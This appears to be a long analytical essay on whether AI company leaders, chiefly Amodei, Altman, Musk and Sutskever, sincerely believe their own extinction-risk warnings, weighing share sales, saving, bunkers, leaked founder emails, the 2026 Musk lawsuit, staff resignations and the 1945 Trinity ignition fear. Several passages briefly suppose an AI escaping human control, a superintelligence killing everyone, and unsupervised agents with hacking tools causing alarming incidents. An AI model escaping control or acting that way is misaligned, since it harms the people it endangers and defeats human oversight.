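Selling shares can't protect an executive from human extinction the way selling a house could protect a banker who foresaw the housing crash, because he wouldn't be alive to enjoy the money afterwards. His investments matter only if people survive, as does Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Amazon, so the investment that is best at a 1% risk of extinction is also best at 25%. If he expects AI to be extremely profitable as long as it doesn't kill everyone, he should keep his AI shares at either level of risk. A founder who sold most of his AI shares would more likely be doubting AI's commercial future, or diversifying,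 than fearing extinction.

The risk should still affect how much he saves, because he may not live to spend his savings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone would save half his wealth if he were sure to survive, and that each doubling of his spending adds the same amount to his well-being. He should save 49.7% if the risk of extinction before he can spend the savings is 1%, and 43% if it is 25%.

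There is some evidence that people save less when they think they are more likely to die early. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a few studies which found that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, though they think these studies have severe limitations.

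A loan is the closest thing to a bet on extinction, because the borrower gets the money now and repays it only if people survive. In Chow and colleagues' example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year should be willing to pay up to 100% interest for that year. By the same reasoning, if Amodei's 25% were a risk of extinction spread over ten years, he could justify paying about 2.9 percentage points more interest a year than he otherwise would.

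Chow and colleagues use this logic to ask what financial markets as a whole expect. If many people thought AI would soon kill everyone, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. If they thought AI would soon make everyone rich, they would do the same, because they would need their savings less. A standard formula combines the two effects:

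r = ρ + σ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they will be dead), g is economic growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time.

Their model predicts a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9% if transformative AI has a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year and, once it arrives, a 15% chance of causing extinction. Without such AI, it predicts 2.8%. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that either powerful AI was further off than many researchers thought or the market was wrong.

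Even if the market is right about when powerful AI will arrive, we can infer almost nothing from the interest rate about the probability that it causes extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised that probability from 0% to 100%, their predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The market might also fail to reflect what well-informed people believe. Chow and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects powerful AI soon should bet on rising interest rates. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. An investor who doesn't expect that would do better to spend more now, and even a billionaire can't spend enough to affect global interest rates. That would take tens of millions of people saving less. Every AI company leader could therefore privately expect a catastrophe without any visible effect on the market.

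At least one person with influence over an AI company made the bet. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, had written publicly that he was or had been betting against 30-year government bonds. He risked his own money, so the bet is good evidence that he took rapid AI progress seriously. It is much weaker evidence that he expected it to end badly, because the bet could also pay off if AI brought rapid growth.

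### What AI leaders have done with their money

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates that Anthropic's seven founders together held about 1.69 billion shares in September 2026. The company's IPO prospectus listed all seven as possible sellers but left blank how many shares each would sell. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering were new, so existing shareholders sold about 24 million. Even if the founders had sold all of those, they would have sold only about 1.4% of their holdings.

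The founders had little choice about keeping the rest. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* report that they agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 365 days. Anthropic's shares fell as much as 10% before trading opened on their second day, amid fears that insiders would sell, so even after the restriction ends, a founder who wants to protect the company's value or reputation will have a reason to keep his shares, whatever he believes about AI.

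The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* describes the pledge as 80% of each founder's personal equity. At the $83 offer price, Amodei's 240.6 million shares and options were worth about $20 billion, so he would give up about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion, still enough to buy nearly anything he wanted.

Amodei's pledge is poor evidence that he fears extinction, because he gave a different reason for it. Fortune (2026) quotes his concern about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". People can worry about that without expecting AI to kill anyone. He wrote in the same essay that Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth billions, and that the company would match their donations. Matching increases the good each donation does, so it gives even employees who aren't worried about AI a reason to donate.

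The timing and purpose of the gifts would be more revealing. Chow and colleagues point out that a philanthropist who expects powerful AI soon has reason to spend early, and even to borrow money for AI safety research. Amodei has started giving, and Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million shares Amodei once owned are now in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price, or roughly 2% of what he has pledged. But money can stay in such a fund for years, and the share count doesn't show whether any of it has reached safety researchers.

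Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that was true, he had less financial reason than most founders to play down the danger. But he may have wanted power or a place in history more than money, and he had other investments that could benefit from OpenAI's growth, such as his shares in the chip company Cerebras. Someone who expected AI to make money unimportant, through either abundance or extinction, might also have turned down equity.

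Some people outside the companies have changed how they save. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* reported in 2025 that Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wasn't putting money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar explanation, but he also expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension. This makes saving hard to interpret, since a person can stop saving because he expects to be dead or because he expects to be provided for. Both men campaign on AI risk and told a journalist about their choices, so the choices weren't private.

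The same test doesn't work for the founders. Someone with $20 billion doesn't need a retirement account and could double his household spending without noticeably affecting his savings.

### Records for a better study

Researchers could learn more from the companies' employees, who are numerous and mostly still have to plan for old age. A study could copy Cheng and colleagues' design by comparing several hundred AI researchers with software engineers of similar age and pay at other companies. Property and mortgage records are often public, and the firms that manage pension plans could release anonymized data on retirement contributions, which are private.

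Such a study would also have to separate fear of extinction from hope of abundance. Researchers could privately ask employees how soon they expect powerful AI and how likely they think it is to end in catastrophe, then compare those who expect it equally soon but disagree about the danger. If Chow and colleagues' model is right, the difference in saving would be small, so the study would need many participants.

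The most useful public records on the leaders themselves will be Form 4 filings, which company insiders in the United States must make when their holdings change. Malmendier and Tate used them to see when executives exercised their options. Anthropic's insiders now have to file them, and OpenAI's will if it goes public. The filings will show when a founder sells or gives away shares, but not what he does with the money. Researchers would need his tax returns and records of grants from his donor-advised funds to see how much he gave to safety research, and whether he gave it early enough to help prevent the catastrophe he had warned about.

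## Bunkers, stockpiles and other survival preparations

Unlike an executive's shares, which would be worthless if the world ended, a bunker is worth its price only if something terrible happens. An executive who builds one therefore seems to be betting on catastrophe. If he also tries to keep it secret, he isn't building it for publicity. Journalists have written about such shelters for a decade, though some have exaggerated what their sources said.

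### Altman's own account

A 2016 New Yorker profile, in a passage reprinted by SFist, quoted Altman telling some founders that he prepared for survival. He had helped found OpenAI the year before and was also running Y Combinator, which backs start-ups. He said he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

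He said his friends talked about the end of the world when they got drunk. He thought there was some chance that a lethal synthetic virus would be released within twenty years, because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious. The other popular scenarios were an AI that attacks people and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

Most of the list suits a virus or a war better than an AI attack. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive fallout, and a gas mask would not protect anyone from a superintelligence. Altman's backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Harrison Dupré nonetheless presents the stockpile as a precaution against "AI-inflicted armageddon". Another article, from Futurism, mentions the virus and AI scenarios but not nuclear war.

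In 2023 a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked Altman whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. According to Business Insider, he said he had "structures" but not a bunker, and added that "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements. When Von called that a bunker, Altman disagreed, but said he had been thinking of building a good one, "not because of AI" but because people were dropping bombs again. This last quotation comes from a machine transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), so the wording may be slightly off.

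### What others have reported or guessed

Zuckerberg's shelter is the best documented. Wired reported in December 2023 that his 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would include an underground space of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. A year later he confirmed to Bloomberg that the space existed, but described it as "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement" (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*). Talk of a "vast underground city" came from guesses by building workers.

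The whole compound cost roughly $270 million, according to Morris (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg's reported $100 million compound in Hawaii*. Gentleman's Journal's *Survival of the richest* gives that figure, including land, as the cost of the bunker. Besides the shelter, the plans show two mansions totalling 57,000 square feet, a gym with pools, and 11 treehouses linked by rope bridges. The shelter makes up about 8% of the combined floor space of the mansions and shelter, so it probably accounts for a small part of the cost.

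Thiel has a passport and a large property in New Zealand. The Conversation describes his plan for a bunker-like lodge there as "stymied". He doesn't run a frontier AI company, so his property is relevant mainly because Altman planned to use it.

The most quoted statistic is a guess by Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. In January 2017 he told The New Yorker that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker, according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). He may have been counting holiday homes too, since Fox News' *Tech billionaires reportedly stock up on ‘apocalypse insurance’* (2017) quotes him saying that buying a house in New Zealand is "kind of a wink, wink, say no more".

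The bunker remark most closely tied to AI came from Ilya Sutskever in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told colleagues, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that he wanted it to protect OpenAI's scientists because he expected governments everywhere to want the technology. He added that using the bunker would be optional.

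Hao heard about this exchange from a researcher who was there. Two other sources told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker, according to the extract on Slashdot. *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, by Al-Sibai, wrongly describes them as witnesses to the same exchange. Their actual account is more useful because it suggests that he wasn't making a one-off joke. VICE leaves out his reason and ends with "At least he'll always have his bunker", although Hao describes only a plan. The researcher, not Sutskever, said that some people at OpenAI expected AGI to bring about a "rapture".

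| Person | Preparation | Basis | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2016 | supplies, guns, gold and land | first-hand | virus, AI, nuclear war |
| Altman, 2023 | "structures" | first-hand | none |
| Altman, 2025 | reinforced basements | first-hand | bombs |
| Zuckerberg | underground shelter | first-hand that it exists; size and fittings reported | none |
| Thiel | New Zealand property and passport | reported | collapse of society |
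| Over half of Silicon Valley's billionaires | bunkers and similar "insurance" | guessed by Hoffman | various |
| Sutskever | a bunker before AGI's release | reported | governments that want AGI |
| Musk | underground facilities | rumoured | none |

### Catastrophes a shelter could survive

Altman's 2023 answer makes sense if "AGI goes wrong" means that a superhuman system sets out to kill everyone. A system capable of that could presumably also find people in bunkers or wait for their food to run out. A bunker is almost useless to someone who expects this kind of catastrophe, so not having one is no sign that a leader is insincere about extinction risk.

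A shelter could help with other AI disasters. If somebody used a model to design a virus or attack the power grid, a family with its own food and electricity could wait for months in a remote place. The odds leaders state may include disasters like these, since most leaders don't say exactly what their figures cover. But the same shelter would protect its owner from a natural virus or an ordinary power failure, so an observer can't tell from the shelter alone which danger the owner had in mind.

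Some owners may be more afraid of people than of AI. Hoffman said some of the rich feared a backlash against Silicon Valley over artificial intelligence. A leader could believe AI is completely safe and still worry that millions of people who had lost their jobs to it would attack him.

Sutskever's bunker was also meant to protect against people. If he had thought that AGI would probably kill everyone, he would have had little reason to build a bunker for his researchers before releasing it. His remark is good evidence that he expected AGI to be powerful enough for governments to fight over. It is much weaker evidence that he expected AGI to escape human control, although he may have believed that too.

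A private bunker might fail even in a survivable disaster. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has met wealthy people planning such retreats, thinks the bunkers would probably not protect their owners for long, because closed ecosystems are fragile and contamination can get in. He also told The Independent that "successful prepping is a team sport", because neighbours who are struggling to survive will come and break down the door.

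### The cost to a billionaire

For someone rich enough, though, even a shelter that would probably fail can be worth buying. A $100 million shelter costs 0.1% of a $100 billion fortune, the same share that a household with $500,000 spends when it buys $500 worth of smoke alarms and a fire extinguisher. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and at that value the $500 is well spent if it lowers one person's risk of death by one in 20,000. If a billionaire values his own life in the same proportion to his wealth, the same reduction in risk justifies the shelter. If he values his life only as much as his entire fortune, the shelter is worth buying if it lowers his risk by one in 1,000.

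Suppose, with invented numbers, that he sees a 1% chance of a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic during his lifetime, and thinks the shelter would save him in half of those cases. The shelter then has a 0.5% chance of saving his life, five times the stricter of the two thresholds. He should build it even if he is certain that AI is harmless, and raising his estimate of AI risk to 25% doesn't change the decision.

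Building a shelter suggests only that its owner puts the combined probability of all the dangers it might help him survive above some very low minimum. Altman's 2016 supplies are even weaker evidence, because an ordinary household could afford most of them, apart from the gold and the land.

### Other reasons for a fortified house

Many people who don't run AI companies have made similar preparations. Quartz, citing the same New Yorker article, reports that Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses would be hard to find if society collapsed. A venture capitalist bought weapons and took archery classes, and a former Facebook executive equipped five acres on an island with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

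AI was seldom the main worry of the wealthy people making these preparations. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff describes five very wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds who asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday* opens with a list of survivalists' fears that includes politics, water shortages and nuclear war, but not AI. Business Insider reports that Rising S, which makes luxury bunkers, received 200 of its 232 high-end orders in the five years to 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the boom in bunkers began before most people had thought much about AI.

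Some of the leaders' own preparations are old as well. According to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, work on Zuckerberg's ranch may have begun as early as 2014, more than a decade before he hired Alexandr Wang to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. He could have added the shelter to the plans later. He also planned treehouses and raises cattle there, so he wanted the ranch for more than survival. Altman bought a $15.7 million ranch in California's Napa Valley during the pandemic. It has no mobile phone service and would make a reasonable hiding place, but he spends his weekends there hiking with his family, according to Munis (2026) in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine*.

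AI executives also have to worry about being attacked. Munis reports that a 20-year-old allegedly attacked Altman's San Francisco house with a petrol bomb in April 2026 and allegedly threatened to set fire to one of OpenAI's offices. Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and son, hoping to deter the next attacker. He had mentioned his reinforced basements nine months earlier, so this attack can't be why he had them. But famous and very rich people already had reason to fear intruders, and any AI executive who now strengthens his house has an obvious motive unrelated to extinction.

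### How much a bunker reveals

If fear of AI were the main reason for building shelters, we would expect the most worried leaders to have the most elaborate ones. But Zuckerberg, who has played down the danger, has the best-documented shelter of the five. Amodei, who gives the highest odds of disaster, doesn't appear in any of these accounts, though he may have kept his preparations secret. Denials are weak evidence, because an executive with a bunker has reasons to hide it. Admitting to it could attract burglars and would show the public that he plans to shelter from a disaster they would have to face.

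Having a shelter or retreat is weak evidence of what a wealthy technology leader believes about AI risk. Suppose that half of those who dismiss the risk have one, taking Hoffman's guess as a rough guide, and that 60% of those who believe in double-digit odds do, which is an invented figure. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2. If we start with a 50% probability that a leader believes in such odds, learning that he has a shelter raises it to 55%, and learning that he has none lowers it to 44%. Hoffman may have guessed much too high. If the true shares were 10% of sceptics and 15% of believers, a shelter would raise the probability to 60%, and the lack of one would lower it only to 49%.

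Both calculations overstate the evidence if the belief in question is that AI could kill everyone. Executives who believe this wouldn't expect a bunker to protect them, so they should build shelters at about the same rate as sceptics. The ratio is then close to 1, and a shelter should hardly change a reader's view of what its owner believes.

The date of a purchase could be much more revealing than the purchase itself. Suppose property records showed that an executive had bought remote land just after an alarming internal test, before the public heard about it. If 5% of believers and 0.5% of sceptics would do that (these figures are also invented), the purchase would raise the probability that he was a believer from 50% to 91%. Even then, he would probably be afraid of a disaster that he expected some people to survive.

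## Private letters, memos, testimony and colleagues' accounts

Leaders' houses, shares and safety budgets are consistent with several beliefs about AI risk, so it helps to know what they told each other when they didn't expect the public to read it. A public warning about AI can attract investors and recruits. A private warning is less able to do so, and someone who gives one before starting a company has no product to promote. If leaders voiced the same fear privately before they had companies, it is harder to argue that they talk about catastrophe only for effect.

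Much of the evidence comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The court filings include years of emails between the founders. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, reproduces them, and its compiler checked each one for accuracy.

### Altman's emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before the founders announced OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives the same wording. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like employees of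 a successful start-up.

Altman made this argument from counterfactual risk before he had an AI company to defend, so he can't have invented it later as an excuse. Since he asked whether humanity could stop AI, he presumably saw a reason to stop it. But he didn't name a danger or estimate its likelihood in that email, and he may have worried mainly about Google owning the technology.

He was more specific afterwards. In June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the researchers' financial reward should not depend on what they built. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied about the nonprofit's independence and the staff's pay but didn't mention that requirement.

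Altman was also asking for help from Musk, who was very rich and already feared AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people who believed in the danger and 5% of sceptics would have written such emails. If the probability that Altman believed in it starts at 50%, the emails raise it to 86%. If 15% of sceptics would have written them to win Musk's support, it rises only to 67%. The emails are evidence only of what he believed in 2015. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think humanity would go extinct.

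In the June email, Altman also planned how to present his concern. He had a letter about regulation ready to discuss, but proposed waiting to release it until the project was under way. He would then say that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed, although he had clearly been thinking about them already. A leader can therefore plan the timing and framing of a public warning and still believe it.

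### Recruitment and fear in the same email

Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. A few weeks later someone sent Musk an article arguing that OpenAI's policy of sharing its research could help an unscrupulous person build an unsafe AI. Ilya Sutskever answered that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

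The founders' public case for openness was therefore not fully candid. But they took the article's scenario seriously enough to plan for it, in an email they had no reason to think outsiders would see. If they had thought the danger was imaginary, they could have told Musk to ignore the article.

In January 2018 Greg Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he meant it, at least one founder thought the problem was far easier than OpenAI's later warnings suggest. However, Musk had written a few hours earlier that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Brockman was trying to keep his support. In his own email, Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

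### The quarrel over who would control AGI

OpenAI's founders wrote most openly about danger in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company and Musk wanted to run it. Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", with his influence falling to about 25% as the board grew. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure still gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to a structure that would let Musk become the dictator, and nine minutes later he wrote that he had had enough.

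They also told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The next day Altman replied to the group that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to notes that Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, sent to Musk, Altman had lost trust in the two men and found their messages childish at times.

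These emails are strong evidence that the founders expected AGI to be enormously powerful, but weaker evidence that they expected it to kill everyone, because arguing about who will control AGI assumes that someone can. Musk's private messages also focus on control. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A leader who gives 10–20% odds that AI "goes bad" might be thinking largely of the wrong person gaining control of it.

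Musk also talked about extinction early on. A New York Times account, quoted in the comments on the archive, describes him arguing at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who wanted different kinds of intelligence to compete. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Musk has said the insult was "the last straw". One commenter suspects that Musk would have found another reason to build AGI himself if Page had not given him one. That may be so, but it concerns his motive for starting a company, and he could have wanted to be the one who saved humanity while also believing it was in danger.

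In the most revealing passage of the September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't objected to Musk's control sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They gained nothing by saying so. They apparently believed that the future of the world was at stake, yet they nearly accepted Musk's control for the sake of their shares.

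### The 2026 trial

The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk was seeking tens of billions of dollars and Altman's removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so both men had a lot to gain from being believed.

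Testimony is usually better evidence than an interview because witnesses can be punished for lying, but that helps little when the testimony is a forecast. When Musk told the jurors that AI could kill us all, nobody could have proved that he privately thought otherwise. The judge also warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, according to ABC News. The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury therefore didn't have to decide who had been sincere about safety.

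Witnesses said much more about whether Altman and Musk could be trusted. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for the board, RTÉ reports. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman did not always tell the truth and that Musk had created chaos among the executives.

### Evidence about honesty

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on similar material. One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying", according to Tech Brew. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020, kept more than 200 pages of notes and wrote in them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the documents as accumulated "alleged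 deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote these documents while they still worked there.

If the accusations are true, they make Altman's words weaker evidence of what he believes, but they don't show that he secretly dismisses the danger. A dishonest executive might exaggerate his fear to impress safety researchers, or hide it to reassure investors. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest believer would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.6 and an honest sceptic with probability 0.1. If we initially think there is a 50% chance that an executive believes in the danger, and we know he is honest, his warning raises that to 86%. If there is an even chance that he says whatever suits his audience, and such a person would give the warning half the time whatever he believed, it rises only to 65%.

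Amodei's notes are better evidence about Amodei. He had argued for the charter's promise to help a rival, and preserving it was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger under that clause. Amodei evidently wanted the promise to work, even though he had no company of his own to promote and keeping the promise could have made his employer lose the race. He may also have been building a case against Altman, but that doesn't explain why he chose this clause as his main demand.

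Two other private remarks give some idea of what Altman's colleagues feared. Nolan quotes Murati telling staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever saying that Altman shouldn't "have the finger on the button". Sutskever was comparing AGI to a nuclear weapon, and had also talked of building a bunker before releasing it. Neither remark is evidence of what Altman himself thought about the danger.

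### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

In his resignation thread of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread. If Coxon is right, leaders' public risk estimates are lower than their real ones, the opposite of what the "doom marketing" theory claims.

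He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly. On his account, Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings and have persuaded themselves to go ahead anyway.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, weeks before the company was expected to go public, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). This financial sacrifice makes it hard to doubt that he believes what he wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of what Amodei believes. Coxon named no executive and quoted no private conversation, and Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* describes him as relatively junior, so he may have heard little from Anthropic's leaders.

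Similar resignations had happened before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low, but feared a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post about present models and did not disown him.

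Hubinger's "we" is vague, though, and the number is his own estimate. He is also a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, so he probably didn't learn his fear from Amodei. But Anthropic's leaders chose him to lead alignment research, which is easier to explain if they share some of his concern.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their human overseers, came closest to describing the leaders' own level of concern. Writing in a personal capacity, he said: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that developers continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals.

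Marks's claim that senior staff are "more concerned" is surprising if companies tend to promote optimists, as we might expect. Senior staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models and test results first. But Anthropic's most senior people include founders who left OpenAI partly over safety, so the pattern could instead reflect who joined early. It may not hold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Marks published no survey to support the claim. "More concerned" could also describe someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% or at 30%.

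### The sceptics' replies

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing before the share sale. The marketing explanation fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his shares and told people that his former employer was acting irresponsibly. It fits Hubinger a little better, because he kept his job. But a company that wanted to boast about its product's power would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling it.

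Other critics complained that Coxon offered no proof. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no non-public information about either company. Forlini agrees that he should have been more specific, though she thinks his message still has value. The criticism is strongest for his claims about the leaders, because readers can check whether he resigned but not which executives he heard or what they told him.

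In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the frightening incidents involve only AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents while losing almost none of their projected revenue, although he gives no figures. He guesses that they continue because many of their leaders and staff hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the leaders are sincere but have poor reasons for their beliefs. Colleagues who share an ideology would also repeat the same fears to each other in private, so their agreement is evidence of sincerity but hardly any evidence that the fears are justified.

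### Who chose the documents

Private messages can be as carefully written as public ones. When Musk complained in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman asked Zilis what to say. Then, trying to calm a powerful critic, he told Musk that OpenAI's structure let the board cancel all equity "if needed for safety".

Litigants also decide which messages the public sees. OpenAI published its own selection to show that Musk had wanted majority equity and full control, while Musk needed emails in which the founders promised a nonprofit. Neither side had much reason to look for messages estimating the chance of extinction or dismissing the idea. The published copies also vary slightly. The court's version of Sutskever's September 2017 email and OpenAI's version refer to a non-solicit agreement in different words, though the difference doesn't affect his argument about control.

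The lawsuit also produced far more of Musk's and Altman's correspondence than of anyone else's. Hassabis appears in it mainly as someone the others feared, and nothing he wrote shows whether he was afraid too. For Amodei, there are the notes from his years at OpenAI but no comparable record from Anthropic, where he has had to decide whether to act on his fears when doing so would hurt his own company.

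## Historical cases of people who proceeded despite believing the work dangerous

It may be decades before outsiders can read what Anthropic's leaders told each other about the danger of AI. For some older technologies, the private records are at least partly public, so we can compare what people believed with what they did.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss whether the heat of an atomic bomb could set off a much more powerful hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the same heat would do to the air. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release energy that might make others fuse, until the whole atmosphere was burning. Hans Bethe, who was also there, told the story to the journalist Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory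 at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to report it to his superior, Arthur Compton.

Air can keep burning this way only if fusion heats it faster than radiation cools it. Bethe quickly worked out that this was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later did the calculation more thoroughly. In a 1946 report, he and two colleagues chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and still found that the air would always lose more energy than it gained, according to the extract in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They conceded a "distant" chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

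Bethe told Horgan that by the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, he was completely certain that ignition would not happen. He worried only that a part he had helped design might fail and spoil the explosion. But Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee, more cautiously, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He may just have been speaking as a careful scientist, or he may later have remembered being more confident than he was.

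An observer at Trinity couldn't have distinguished Bethe from someone who saw a small chance of destroying the world and accepted it. Compton may have been such a person. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large.

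In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) doubts that anyone could have calculated the figure attributed to Compton, because Konopinski's report contains nothing to derive it from. Bethe offered several explanations over the years. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, and in 2000 told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that showed him gambling with humanity's future. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because people often leave mistakes in magazines uncorrected.

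Even if Buck's story is true, Compton is a poor precedent for today's AI leaders. Amodei's 25% is more than 80,000 times Compton's limit. Compton would have gone ahead because he thought the risk was below a limit he had set, but none of the AI leaders has named a probability of catastrophe at which he would stop.

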